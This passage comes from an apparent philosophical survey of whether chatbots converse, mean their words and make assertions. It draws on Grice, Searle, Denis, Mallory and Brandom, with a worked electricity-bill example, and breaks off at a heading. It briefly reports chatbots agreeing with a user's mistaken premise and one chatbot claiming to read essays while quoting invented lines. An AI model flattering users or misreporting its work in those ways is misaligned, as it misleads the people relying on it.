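# Chatbots as conversation partners in problem-solving, and what honesty in conversation requires of them

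## The question and the ideas it rests on

A chatbot is a computer program that answers people in ordinary language, turn by turn. Today's chatbots run on large language models, neural networks that developers first train to predict text and then train further to answer users. Many people use chatbots to look things up, and many also use them to work through problems. The user describes what has gone wrong, the chatbot suggests a cause, the user objects or adds a fact, and the chatbot revises its suggestion.

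Some researchers already describe chatbots as partners in problem-solving. Sun, Islam and Wang (2026), in *Conversational AI as a Collaborative Partner*, report early observations of teams that solve problems with a conversational AI. The AI mostly confirmed and clarified what team members already shared when their first attempts agreed, but it did more when the attempts differed, recomputing results and helping to reconcile the accounts. *Some hypotheses on how chatbots work in problem-solving-driven conversations* (2026) asks, as an open question, what chatbots can and cannot do as "genuine conversation partners".

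In a minimal sense, a conversation partner is a participant whose turns respond to the other's and help determine where the conversation goes, and joint problem-solving is the work of two parties who build and revise a shared account of a problem. Stronger definitions also require the partner to understand what the other says, share the other's aim, or answer for its own claims. Philosophers disagree about which of these conditions a chatbot could meet and whether partnership requires them.

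### Three questions

Part of the disagreement comes from asking several questions at once. Denis (2026), in *Conversing with a Conversational Agent*, separates three of them. The first is whether the exchange is really a conversation. The second is what standing the chatbot has in it, including whether it believes or intends anything and whether it answers for what it says. The third is whether what comes out of the exchange counts as knowledge, and whether the user should believe it.

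Whether a chatbot genuinely converses and whether its output can be trusted are separate questions. Denis describes a researcher who asks a chatbot for sources, receives a reference to a paper that does not exist, checks it, objects, and gets a revised answer. Denis counts this as a genuine conversation because it includes a request, a reply, an objection and a revision, yet nobody should have cited the reference. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. On widely held theories of meaning, a chatbot's output literally means nothing because no intention to communicate lies behind it, and users who treat it as speech engage in a kind of make-believe. They can still learn about the world from it, roughly as they learn from a scientific instrument, and Mallory allows that trusting a bot may sometimes be more rational than trusting a person.

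The questions are related. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) approaches conversation through assertion, the act of putting a claim forward as true, and argues that if chatbots cannot assert, it is hardly plausible that they converse. But even if they can assert, any particular assertion may still be incorrect.

In everyday use, people easily confuse the questions. People work out what others think and want by talking with them, and In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* points out that chatbots engage the same cognitive channel, so users form beliefs about the machine quickly and with little effort. They can easily infer from a fluent reply that the chatbot has a mind, and from its having a mind that it is a reliable informant, but neither inference is justified.

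### How a chatbot produces a turn

*Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) defines a large language model, in the simplest terms, as a program that generates continuations of a given text. The program works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It takes a sequence of tokens as input and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. The software picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. If *c* stands for the text so far and *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ for the tokens of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is

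*p*(*y*₁, …, *y*ₙ | *c*) = *p*(*y*₁ | *c*) × *p*(*y*₂ | *c*, *y*₁) × … × *p*(*y*ₙ | *c*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁).

Each factor depends on everything before it, so an early slip in a reply becomes part of the input for the rest.

The probabilities come from training. Developers run the model over text, compare its predictions with the tokens that follow, and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the error. Connolly reports in *Conversations with Chatbots*, a 2023 chapter, that LaMDA, an early dialogue model from Google, had 137 billion parameters and was trained on 1.56 trillion words of public dialogue and web text.

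A model with this training alone only continues text. Given a question, it may generate four more, as if continuing a quiz. Connolly stresses that a chatbot is a larger system than the model. A turn-taking program collects the user's message, adds the earlier turns and some developer instructions that the user does not see, and passes all of this to the model. The model's output appears on the screen as the chatbot's turn. In the basic arrangement, only the transcript carries over from one turn to the next, although some products add notes from earlier conversations. A number that the user mistyped in her first message is therefore still in the input ten turns later.

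Further training changes which continuations are likely. Developers train the model on good answers that people have written. They also ask people to compare answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and adjust the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ratings are an imperfect guide to quality. Miehling, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models in Dialogue*, argued that such training encourages models to give an answer no matter what, even when asking the user a question would have helped her more. Their argument concerns the models of that time, but the pressure exists wherever raters prefer a confident answer to a question.

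Developers now also train models on problems whose answers can be checked. The model attempts mathematical problems with known results or writes programs that must pass tests, and the training reinforces the attempts that succeed. The reward then depends on whether the result is right, regardless of what a rater would think of the wording. But this method works only where someone can write a check, and there is no answer key for a question like why one household's electricity bill went up.

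Models with this kind of training commonly write out intermediate steps before they answer. The steps are more tokens, and they help because later tokens depend on them. Once the result of a subtraction is in the text, for example, the next operation can use it. Some interfaces show this text, some show a summary and some hide it. Designers can also treat it as part of the presentation, so text labelled "thinking" is not guaranteed to show how the chatbot reached its answer. *Watching AI Think* (2026) compared a chatbot that showed no thinking with versions that displayed reflections on emotional support or on expertise before the reply, to see how users' impressions of the chatbot changed.

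Tools give the model more to work with. The model generates a request in a fixed format, for example for a web search or a calculation. The surrounding software carries out the request and inserts the result into the model's input, and the model continues from there. A chatbot with a search tool can find this month's electricity prices, but it has no access to the reading on the user's meter unless someone connects the meter or the user types in the reading.

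A chatbot's design does not clearly settle whether it has beliefs, intentions or knowledge. Connolly concludes that nothing in the design justifies attributing these to it, but he also reports the reply of Reuben Cohn-Gordon, who suspects that people underrate "mere" next-word prediction because they picture the autocomplete on a phone. Next-word prediction does not determine how a chatbot behaves either. *Confirmation Bias in Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) traces the tendency to go along with a user's premise to the prediction of whatever text best fits the direction of the conversation. But transcripts contain corrections too, and further training can make a correction the more likely continuation.

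### Grice's principle and maxims

Judging a chatbot's turns requires a standard of good conversation, and the usual starting point is the work of the philosopher Paul Grice. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) observed that the remarks in a conversation are normally connected. The speakers recognise a common purpose, or at least a direction, and expect each other to contribute what it requires at each stage. He called this the Cooperative Principle. Under it he placed more specific rules, the maxims, in four categories, and he gave a parallel from practical life for each category.

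Under Quantity, the speaker should say as much as the purpose requires and no more. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six. Under Quality, the speaker should try to say what is true, and so should say nothing he believes false or lacks adequate evidence for. A cook who needs sugar does not expect to be handed salt. The only maxim of Relation is "Be relevant". A person mixing the ingredients for a cake has no use at that moment for a good book, or even for an oven cloth, though the cloth may be useful later. Manner concerns how to say something, which should be clear, unambiguous, brief and orderly. A helper in the kitchen should make it plain what he is contributing and do it promptly.

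Some maxims matter more than others. Grice thought that a long-winded speaker deserves milder criticism than one who says what he believes to be false. He also distinguished quietly breaking a maxim, which is liable to mislead, from openly opting out by declaring that one can say no more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) describes the clash between maxims that matters most in problem-solving, where a speaker must either say less than the other wants to know or claim more than the evidence supports.

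Hearers use the maxims to work out what a speaker implies beyond the literal words. Grice called this implied meaning implicature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells his example of a driver who says he is low on petrol and is told that there is a station around the corner. The reply would be pointless if the station were closed, so the driver infers that the other person has reason to think it is open. The person replying can cancel this implication by adding that they do not know whether the station is open.

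This account is hard to apply to chatbots. In Grice's analysis, the hearer supposes that the speaker believes what is implied, and the speaker expects the hearer to work that out. Connolly argues that if chatbots have no beliefs, they cannot imply anything, and people cannot imply anything to them. Yet he told a chatbot that he had been delighted when a film's credits started rolling, and it replied as if he had disliked the film. Either the analysis needs a looser notion of belief, or something else in the system plays the role of belief.

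The maxims can still be used to judge the text a chatbot produces. Miehling and colleagues apply them to sample dialogues. In one, a user who has been discussing the cost of owning a home writes that she meant "tax", which could refer to a tax on the purchase or a yearly tax on the property, and the best reply is to ask which. They also split Quality into truthfulness, which is whether a statement matches the facts, and honesty, which is whether it matches what the speaker believes. Outsiders can check truthfulness against evidence, but checking honesty generally requires some access to the speaker's internal state, and for a chatbot it presupposes that there is an internal state for the statement to match. They add two categories to Grice's four: benevolence, which covers harmful content, and transparency about the limits of what the system knows and can do.

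### Asking, inquiring, persuading

What counts as a good contribution depends on the kind of dialogue. *Types of Dialogue, Dialectical Relevance and Textual Congruity* (Walton and Macagno, 2007) uses Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe's 1995 classification of dialogues by the situation they start from and the goal the parties pursue together. Three of its six types matter most for work with chatbots. The others are negotiation, deliberation about what to do, and eristic dialogue (verbal fighting).

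In an information-seeking dialogue, one party lacks information that the other is in a position to have, as when a tourist asks a shopkeeper the way to the central station. The relation is unequal, and nobody has to prove anything. An inquiry starts from an open problem that none of the parties can answer, and it succeeds only when all of them accept the same conclusion, based on premises better established than the conclusion itself. A persuasion dialogue starts from a conflict of opinion, and each side tries to persuade the other by arguing from premises the other already accepts.

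Real conversations move between types of dialogue. Walton and Macagno consider a shift legitimate when the second dialogue helps the first, or when both parties agree to a new goal. In their example, a homeowner and a builder bargaining over the depth of a foundation pause to find out what the safety standards require. A shift is illegitimate when one party makes it unilaterally to serve a private purpose, as when someone in a discussion stops weighing arguments and merely defends a position.

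A user and a chatbot can easily treat the same conversation as different types. The user may take a reply as the shopkeeper's answer when the chatbot has only offered a hypothesis that the two would need to test. The strict model of inquiry does not quite fit such work either, because it generally forbids the parties to retract what they have accepted, and people diagnosing a fault together retract things all the time.

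### The electricity bill

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that her monthly electricity bill has risen from €80 to €140. She has just bought a fridge and is sure it caused the increase. She adds that she pays €0.30 per kilowatt-hour (kWh), the energy a 1,000-watt appliance uses in an hour. For simplicity, assume the bill has no fixed charges and the month has 30 days.

An agreeable chatbot would reply that new fridges can use a surprising amount of power and that the fridge is probably the cause. The reply is polite and on topic, but it breaks the maxim of Quality because a short calculation counts against it. At €0.30 per kWh, the €60 rise comes to 200 kWh. A fridge that draws 50 watts on average uses 0.05 kW × 720 hours = 36 kWh in a month, or €10.80. That is 18% of the rise, which leaves 164 kWh unexplained. If the new fridge replaced an old one, it explains even less, because only the difference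 in their power use adds to the bill.

A good partner would show her this calculation and then ask what else in the home uses a lot of electricity. She mentions a 2 kW water heater. If it ran for 100 hours more than in the previous month, or about three hours and twenty minutes more a day, it would account for the missing 200 kWh. If the fridge's 36 kWh are all part of the increase, 82 extra hours would be enough. A faulty thermostat or a changed timer could cause this extra use.

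A higher tariff could also explain the increase. The 200 kWh follow from the bill only if the price stayed at €0.30 per kWh, and she may have taken that price from an old contract. At €0.30, last month's €80 bought about 267 kWh. If she used the same amount this month at €0.525 per kWh, the bill would also be €140. The amounts in euros fit both explanations equally well, so further arithmetic on them can't show whether the heater or the tariff is responsible.

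The number of kilowatt-hours on each bill would help tell them apart. About 467 for the new month would mean that consumption rose and the price did not. About 267 would point to the tariff, and a figure in between, such as 367, would mean that both had gone up, the price to roughly €0.38. The chatbot should ask for these figures before it recommends a plumber or a new supplier. In Grice's terms, this question is the relevant contribution at that stage. It also deals with the clash between Quantity and Quality, since the user wants a cause and the chatbot doesn't yet have the evidence to give one.

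The partner would also have to admit that it has not seen the bill or the meter, that it is assuming her fridge uses 50 watts, and that the supplier may have estimated one of the readings. She could correct the fridge figure using the energy label or a plug-in meter. The sums show that the heater could account for the rise, but only she can find out whether it ran for those hours.

The type of dialogue changes during the exchange. The user opens with a position to defend, and a chatbot that simply argued against her claim about the fridge would keep her in a persuasion dialogue. The chatbot instead proposes an inquiry by asking for the kilowatt-hours, which includes a brief information-seeking stage where she supplies what she knows. If the heater is the cause, they can then deliberate about what to do.

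## Is talk with a chatbot a conversation or a simulation of one?

A sceptic can grant that the exchange about the electricity bill looks like a conversation and still deny that it is one. On this view, participants in a conversation must understand each other's words and intend to communicate something with their own. The sceptic argues that fluent replies show neither understanding nor intention, so the user is dealing with a simulation of conversation, however useful it is.

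Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains and Programs*, gave the best-known argument for the view that a chatbot only simulates conversation. In his thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of rules. Chinese characters come in, the person follows the rules to send other characters out, and readers outside take the replies for those of a Chinese speaker. The person carries out the whole program but understands none of the messages. Searle concluded that running a program is never sufficient by itself for intentionality, the property that makes a thought or remark be about something. He used the programs of Roger Schank's group at Yale as his example, but held that the argument applied to any computer simulation of human mental phenomena. He still accepted that some machines can think, because he counted brains as machines and held that a machine with equivalent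 causal powers could think too.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised a related objection to language models in 2020. According to Denis, they distinguish learning the form of a language from learning the meanings people communicate with it. Mallory notes that they define linguistic meaning in terms of communicative intention. On this view, a system trained only on text could learn which words follow which without learning what people use them to convey.

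These objections are about understanding and meaning. To conclude from them that talk with a chatbot is only simulated conversation, the sceptic must also assume that a real conversation requires understanding on both sides, an assumption Denis argues against.

### Storms, sums and promises

Denis begins by distinguishing two senses of "simulation". People simulate when they pretend, for example by feigning an illness. A device simulates when it reproduces selected properties of a process. A chatbot does not decide to pretend, so the objection must be that it simulates conversation in the second sense, reproducing how conversation looks without doing what conversation consists of.

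When an activity consists of operations on symbols, a machine that carries out those operations may be performing the activity itself, not just simulating it. A computer that multiplies two numbers really does calculate, and a chess program really does make moves. The charge of mere simulation is plainly right for some other processes, such as storms and flight, because a weather model produces no rain and a flight simulator doesn't take anyone anywhere.

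Denis identifies the operations that make up a conversation. The participants address each other, keep to what is relevant, take up earlier contributions, gradually build a shared object of discussion, and can change the direction of the exchange. He draws here on Herbert Clark and Edward Schaefer's work on how speakers build common ground. In his example, a researcher puts a hypothesis to a chatbot, which raises an objection. The researcher disputes the objection, and the chatbot reformulates it. After a few rounds, the two may be discussing a different problem from the one they started with. Denis concludes that uptake, challenge and revision have taken place, regardless of what the machine understands.

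A user's question to a chatbot affects its reply, and that reply affects what the user asks next. A book can also change a reader's mind and provoke objections, but its text stays the same when the reader questions it. If the user with the high bill remembers that her price per kilowatt-hour came from an old contract and says so, the chatbot can withdraw the estimate that depended on that price, which an article about fridges could not do.

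Denis calls this mutual dependence interactional reciprocity, and he distinguishes it from subjective and normative reciprocity, in which each party is a subject who bears responsibility for what it says. The normative idea comes from philosophers such as Robert Brandom, who describes speech as taking on commitments and holding others to theirs. A chatbot can output an apology without remorse, or a promise that binds nobody. Denis accepts that this makes talk with a chatbot different from talk between people, but he still considers it a real conversation, though an asymmetrical one.

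The comparison with multiplication supports less than it may seem to. Everyone agrees on what multiplication requires, and anyone can check the product. Promising is also a symbolic activity, but Denis himself allows that a machine does not make a promise just by producing the right words. His two kinds of reciprocity imply that conversation is partly like multiplying and partly like promising. Anyone can see whether a system takes up a correction, but standing by a claim is closer to keeping a promise.

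Denis also accuses the sceptic of assuming without proof that every genuine conversation requires consciousness and lived intentionality. This is a fair criticism of anyone who goes straight from Searle's Chinese room to the conclusion that nobody converses with a chatbot, because Searle's argument concerns what a program is sufficient for, not what conversation requires. A sceptic who relies on Grice has a better case, because Grice gives a reason why minds matter to conversation. Hearers work out the point of a remark by asking what the speaker believes and wants.

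Denis's list isn't neutral either. "Address" and "challenge" normally describe things people do on purpose, and he applies them to a chatbot because of how its turns fit into the exchange and what they change. The sceptic can reply that the chatbot only produced text that affected the researcher as an objection would.

### Connolly's problem

Connolly describes a difficulty with the appeal to Grice. He sees no grounds for crediting chatbots with beliefs or intentions, but he also thinks they can sustain sophisticated conversations with people. If he is right on both counts, any theory that explains conversation by the participants' beliefs and intentions needs further work before it can explain conversations with chatbots.

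Connolly uses implicature as his test case. Grice's account requires both speaker and hearer to have beliefs, so an ordinary remark would lose its implication just because it was made to a chatbot. Yet when Connolly told a chatbot how delighted he was by a film's closing credits, its reply fitted what the remark implied.

Connolly had that exchange in June 2023 with a customised version of Claude-Instant, an early Anthropic model. He had instructed it to open by asking about the film and to avoid mentioning that it was an AI. One exchange with an old system is weak evidence, but larger tests now exist.

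Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, built a set of 271 implicatures, had linguists check them, and compared models with people. On invented two-turn dialogues, the best model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, recognised 81% of the implied beliefs, against 91% for people. On items from recorded telephone conversations, the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, recognised 60%, against 78% for people, and the other leading models in the comparison did worse than random guessing. Some of the successes are also doubtful, because two models got every implicature from "some" to "not all" right even when the researchers withheld the utterance, so they may have relied on what is usually true.

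The same study tested whether models detect when a speaker takes an implication back. Someone who says they live close to the golf course implies that they play there, but the implication weakens if they add that the house is taking up their time. On the telephone items, Qwen 3 32B Thinking lowered its probability for the implied belief in 84% of cases, close to the human 92%. But it first recognised the implication and then lowered its probability in only 40% of cases, against 72% for people. Most of its failures therefore came from not recognising the implication initially.

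Models have similar trouble with questions. Arai and Ren (2026), in *DRInQ*, kept the wording of a question fixed and varied the situation. A timid guest who asks a host beside an open window "Don't you feel cold?" probably wants the window closed. On 400 hard items, individual people chose the agreed human reading 88% of the time on average, while OpenAI's o3, the best model in the results table, chose it 67% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives different figures, 76% for GPT-4o and 89% for people.) Models often chose a reading stronger than the situation supported. When an older sibling offered to carry a younger one's shopping, a model took the offer to mean that the younger one couldn't cope. On an easier set of prompts, *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o came close to human readings, but it warns against inferring fully human-like competence.

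All of this supports Connolly's claim that chatbots handle some implicatures, though models do much worse on talk that wasn't written for a test. Newer models may do better. In the tests, models also judge a sentence or choose among readings, which is different from keeping up a conversation where a misreading might become apparent two turns later.

Connolly considers several ways out of his problem without settling on one. One is that chatbots do have something that works like belief or intention, even if it differs from the human kind. He mentions a simulated town from 2023 in which software characters driven by language models passed on news, arranged to meet and organised events together. But anyone who argues this still has to show what these states are and how they produce the replies.

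Another way out is to deny that chatbots converse at all, but Connolly thinks this has odd results. He imagines a novelist who writes chapters one and four and has a language model write chapters two and three from her plot notes. If the model's text is meaningless, a reader who doesn't know this moves from meaningful prose to meaningless prose and back without noticing. Likewise, roughly every other turn in a conversation with a chatbot would be meaningless.

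The last option is to require less of speakers. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, building on David Armstrong, suggest replacing intentions with objectives. Intending something requires believing that it is within one's power, but having an objective does not, so a machine without beliefs might have objectives. Connolly finds this promising, though he admits that it does not yet cover implicature, where the speaker also expects the hearer to work out what the speaker believes. Test scores can't be used to choose among these options, since each is compatible with the same outputs.

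### Do the words mean anything?

These disputes rest on the question of whether a chatbot's sentences mean anything. If they don't, the chatbot in Denis's example never objected to the hypothesis, because a meaningless string can't contradict anything.

Mallory argues that chatbots' words have no literal meaning, partly because chatbots lack communicative intentions. He also gives two arguments from the philosophy of language. The first is that words refer to things through chains of use that go back to those things, and some philosophers think only a speaker who intends to repeat a word can extend such a chain. The second is that speech is meaningful because speakers follow conventions, which requires that they could have done otherwise, and a program does only what its programming makes it do. Mallory limits his conclusion to the systems that existed when he wrote, in 2023.

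He then explains why people who talk with chatbots need not be confused. Following the philosopher Kendall Walton, he treats the text as a prop, an object that determines what players in a game of make-believe are to imagine. A doll is a prop when children imagine that it is a baby. Some make-believe teaches people about the real world. Someone who says that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot invites the listener to imagine Italy as a boot, and the listener learns where the town is. When a voice assistant gives eight o'clock as a film's start time, the user imagines that someone has told her so and learns when the film starts. Whether she *knows* this depends on the quality of the machine's data and how it processes them, so a Ouija board can support the same kind of game without anyone learning anything from it.

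Mallory's main example is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s as a parody of a psychotherapist. His secretary had watched him build it, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum took this as a sign of delusion. Mallory points out that someone who really believed in a new form of intelligent life would presumably worry about switching it off at night. He finds it more plausible that the secretary was engrossed in a fiction and wanted privacy, much as a theatregoer can weep for a character without thinking that anyone has died.

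Mallory extends the account to pocket calculators, which puts him in conflict with Denis. A calculator produces marks, and according to Mallory users have to treat them as numerals before they can read off a sum. He thinks that without this practice it makes no sense to ask which function the device is computing. If he is right, Denis's claim that computers really calculate already depends on human interpretation. But this view also makes make-believe very common. If a bookkeeper adding up receipts is engaged in make-believe, the fact that chatbot users are too is hardly a serious limitation of chatbots.

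Stone and Stojnić (2026) point out in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* that three claims cannot all be true: that chatbot output is meaningful, that meaningful output requires communicative intentions, and that chatbots have no such intentions. The second claim leads Mallory to reject the first and appeal to fiction instead. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who regard ChatGPT as a full cognitive agent, reject the third. Stone and Stojnić reject the second, arguing that neither chatbots nor people need communicative intentions to produce meaningful language.

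Their evidence comes from cases where people say something they did not intend to say. A quiz contestant who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats", has said something false and loses the point. The word "rats" kept its ordinary meaning although the speaker did not intend to use it. Similarly, a doctor who texts a nurse "Don't forget the test at 4pm", meaning to text their child, has sent the nurse a meaningful sentence.

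On this account, a sound or string counts as a particular word because of the process that selected it. In a person, a largely automatic mechanism picks a word from a mental store, and that word has a history going back through other speakers to whoever coined it. A language model also acquires its words from text with such a history. During training, its internal representations of "racket" separate into those that predict words like "tennis" and those that predict words like "din", and these representations help determine which words it produces. A wave that happens to carve the letters of "Spain" in the sand has not written a word, because no such process selected it. Once a system has produced a word, the conventions of the language determine its meaning. Stone and Stojnić argue that such conventions also determine what pronouns refer to, which many philosophers think depends on the speaker's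 intentions.

They present this as a theory of human language that covers chatbots without revision, but it abandons the view of meaning that many philosophers inherited from Grice. A defender of that view can reply that slips of the tongue are exceptions for people who usually mean what they say, and that a word could keep its meaning through an occasional slip but have none in a system that never intends anything. This reply weakens the argument from slips, but it does not answer their claim that a word's history and the way a system selects it are enough to give it meaning.

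Stone and Stojnić also argue that critics of chatbots assume that the chatbots' words have meaning. In 2025, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays. It assured her that it was reading every word and quoted lines she had never written. Calling these statements false assumes that they mean something. Mallory could answer that they are false within the make-believe, so this argument is weaker than the one from slips. But it does show that, besides delusion and make-believe, Mallory should consider a third possibility, that a user may simply read the replies as English sentences, true or false, without believing or imagining that anyone is behind them.

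This would be enough for Denis's example. The sentence "The fridge accounts for 18% of the rise" is incompatible with the user's claim that the fridge caused the increase, whether or not anyone means it. But text can be meaningful without being part of a conversation, like the sentences on an automatic sign at a railway station. Stone and Stojnić leave aside whether a chatbot means anything by its output.

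### ELIZA as a test

ELIZA is an awkward case for Denis. It repeated the user's words back to her and asked questions, such as how something made her feel. Its next line depended on what she had typed, so it passes the comparison with the book. It addressed her, it took up her words in a limited way, and she could change the subject. If this is enough for conversation, then a simple pattern-matching program was conversing in the 1960s, and an automated telephone menu comes close to doing so.

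Denis could answer that ELIZA fails the rest of his list. It never proposed a hypothesis that the user could challenge and it could then revise, and any account of a problem came from the user. Connolly observes that chatbots before language models could take turns in a shared language, but could handle few topics and soon became repetitive or nonsensical. But Denis does not specify how many of the operations a system must perform, or how well.

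The electricity bill example offers a way to judge this. Suppose the user corrects her price from €0.30 to €0.40 per kilowatt-hour. The €60 rise now comes to 150 kWh instead of 200, and the fridge's 36 kWh make up 24% of it instead of 18%. A chatbot that takes up the correction will change these figures and anything it had concluded from them. A script like ELIZA's could only turn the new price into another question. A supplier's online bill calculator would redo the sum, but it couldn't respond if she objected that the supplier had only estimated the last reading. Uptake is therefore a matter of degree, and depends on how much of what a user might say would appropriately change what follows. Today's chatbots are far ahead of ELIZA by this measure, though the telephone dialogues suggest that they still miss much of what people imply.

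The other views treat ELIZA and a current chatbot much alike. Searle names ELIZA among the programs his argument covers. Mallory acknowledges that some will fault his account for not explaining what makes newer systems special, and he answers that better technology makes for more convincing characters. Stone and Stojnić hold that even a program that stitches together retrieved passages can produce meaningful text. These positions concern whether a system understands or whether its words have meaning, not how well it takes up a correction. A sceptic may still reserve "conversation" for parties who understand each other, but would then need another word for what the chatbot does with the corrected price, which ELIZA could not do.

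## Can a chatbot assert something and answer for it?

When the chatbot tells the user that her fridge explains only 18% of the rise in her bill, she can treat the figure as an assertion or as an idea to keep or drop as she likes. Assertions matter in joint problem-solving because the parties can build on them. If a speaker has asserted the 18%, the user can ask where it came from, and the speaker then has to defend it or take it back. A speaker who was guessing or telling a story would have no such duty. Until she challenges the assertion, both of them can reason from it.

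### Keeping score

Robert Brandom describes conversation as a kind of scorekeeping, in which the participants keep track of each other's commitments and entitlements. A speaker who asserts something commits herself to it and to what follows from it, and has to give reasons if someone challenges it. She is entitled to the claim if she has good reasons for it, or if she took it from someone who had them. She can lose that entitlement and still be committed to the claim, and then she ought to withdraw it.

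Three turns of the conversation about the bill show how the score changes. Assume for now that the chatbot's turns count as assertions.

| Turn | The user's score | The chatbot's score |
|---|---|---|
| The user says that the new fridge caused the €60 rise and that she pays €0.30 per kWh. | Committed to both claims, and entitled to them until someone challenges them. | Nothing yet. |
| The chatbot replies that €60 buys 200 kWh, that a 50-watt fridge uses 36 kWh a month, and that the fridge therefore explains 18% of the rise. | Still committed to the fridge as the cause, but now has to defend it. | Committed to all three figures and, by implication, to another cause for the other 164 kWh. Entitled to the 200 kWh and the 18% only while the price stands. |
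| The user says that the price came from an old contract and that she doesn't know the current one. | Has withdrawn the price. | Still committed to the 200 kWh and the 18%, but no longer entitled to them. |

After the third turn, the chatbot should withdraw the 200 kWh and the 18%. It can keep the 36 kWh, which depends only on the assumed wattage and the length of the month. It could also offer a new argument that does not need her exact price. If the price was the same in both months, it would have to be about €1.67 per kWh for the fridge's 36 kWh to account for the whole €60, and that is more than five times what she thought she paid.

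Current chatbots can produce turns like these, but a simple program could also fill in the table, and nobody would say that the program had committed itself to anything. For Brandom, a commitment is a social status that a speaker has in the eyes of others. The chatbot's column might record commitments it has taken on, or it might only be the user's notes on a text.

### Function and sanction

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for a system to be able to assert. Its outputs must have a descriptive function, which means roughly that part of their purpose is to get things right. The agents that deal with the system must also be able to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice with norms.

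A language model with only its initial training on text fails the requirement about function, because that training rewards the likely continuation, whether the text is an encyclopedia entry or a horoscope. Developers can train a model further for correctness, or for "groundedness", roughly whether sources support its statements. Butlin and Viebahn accept that such a model's outputs may have a descriptive function, but deny that it can assert, because nobody can sanction it.

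Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne explain in *Chatting with Bots* that sanction, in Butlin and Viebahn's sense, requires listeners to keep track of a speaker's credibility, the speaker to be sensitive to this, and a loss of credibility to be bad for the speaker. Users can keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and training on human ratings may make some models sensitive to such judgments. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that losing credibility is bad for a chatbot. A chatbot would probably have to be conscious, or care about something in itself or its surroundings, for the loss to be bad for it.

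They illustrate this with a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough complaints, it cleans and recalibrates itself. People keep track of its accuracy and it responds to their complaints, but it would be odd to say that it asserts the temperature or that its users have sanctioned it.

Correcting a chatbot in conversation has a similar effect. The user's complaint can change every later reply, but in the basic arrangement the effect ends with the conversation, and the chatbot has lost nothing that mattered to it. The user trusts it less, but that mainly changes what she does, whereas a human adviser who made the same mistake might lose a client.

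Correction in training lasts longer. If raters mark down invented references, the model becomes less likely to invent them for anyone. This looks more like a sanction because it follows from errors and changes later behaviour, but the thermometer's button does the same. The reward is a number that determines how the training procedure changes the model's parameters. Although training aims at high rewards, a low one is bad for the model only if the model has interests, which is the point in dispute.

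In *Meaningful Interaction with Unreal Speakers?*, the computational linguist Schlangen (2025) grants that retraining or abandoning a bad model brings "some semblance of accountability, but only in aggregate". Developers respond to patterns of error across many conversations. A user who called a plumber because of one false statement gets no explanation or correction when the next version makes fewer false statements.

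The journal accepted Butlin and Viebahn's paper in April 2024, before developers widely trained models on problems with checkable answers. Such training strengthens the case that models have a descriptive function, but it does not obviously give them interests. Butlin and Viebahn's verdict therefore still has force, but it depends on a notion of interests that, as Williams and Bayne note, they do not fully explain.

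### Toddlers

Williams and Bayne think that flatly denying that chatbots make assertions fails to explain why they seem to make them. They give three reasons to take chatbot assertion seriously. First, people use chatbots because their outputs are informative often enough, which helps explain why chatbots continue to exist. Second, chatbots seem to do different things with words. People worry when a chatbot invents a reference in answer to a factual question, but not in the same way when it invents a dragon in a bedtime story, presumably because it presents the reference as fact. Third, chatbots behave much as people expect someone making an assertion to behave. They can defend a claim, explain it, avoid contradicting it in the next sentence and retract it when the user shows that it lacks support.

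The argument from behaviour needs some care because Williams and Bayne give no measurements to support their claim that chatbots meet these expectations "to an impressive degree". Also, a chatbot that gives up a correct figure as soon as the user expresses doubt only appears to retract it.

Williams and Bayne also take four objections seriously. Chatbots may not understand their words, may lack the beliefs and intentions that assertion requires, may be unable to keep track of what their hearers think, and may stand outside the norms of assertion. They reply that each of these abilities comes in degrees. A blind person can partly grasp the concept of red through its connections with other concepts, and a model might grasp some concepts this way. It is still unclear whether models have anything like beliefs, though Williams and Bayne read the early evidence as favourable. Models reason unreliably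 about people's minds, but adults in conversation often rely on cruder shortcuts too. Users can also apply their own norms to a chatbot's statements, and some chatbots respond appropriately to correction.

Williams and Bayne compare chatbots to young children. When a parent asks a toddler what she did today, she may answer "zoo!" She may not fully understand the word or know what the listener needs to hear, but she is on her way to making assertions. Williams and Bayne call this stage proto-assertion. They conclude that today's chatbots are also proto-asserters, though their mix of abilities differs from a toddler's. The self-cleaning thermometer is not a proto-asserter, because it cannot explain or defend a reading, or switch from reporting the temperature to telling a story.

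The comparison also raises a problem for Butlin and Viebahn. Williams and Bayne see no robust sense in which losing credibility is bad for a toddler, so a condition that excludes chatbots would seem to exclude toddlers too. Butlin and Viebahn could accept this and say that toddlers do not yet assert. They could also point out that a toddler already has interests and will soon learn what happens when people don't believe her. An improvement in a chatbot's answers does not by itself mean that it is developing in this way.

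Mitchell Green and Jan Michel doubt that it makes clear sense to say that someone has asserted or promised something to some degree. This seems right for promises, because the other person needs to know whether she can count on what the speaker promised. Assertion is similar, because the chatbot's user needs to know whether anyone owes her a defence of the 18%. She can't learn that from the term "proto-assertion", though it may accurately describe how many of the relevant abilities the chatbot has.

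### The airport loudspeaker

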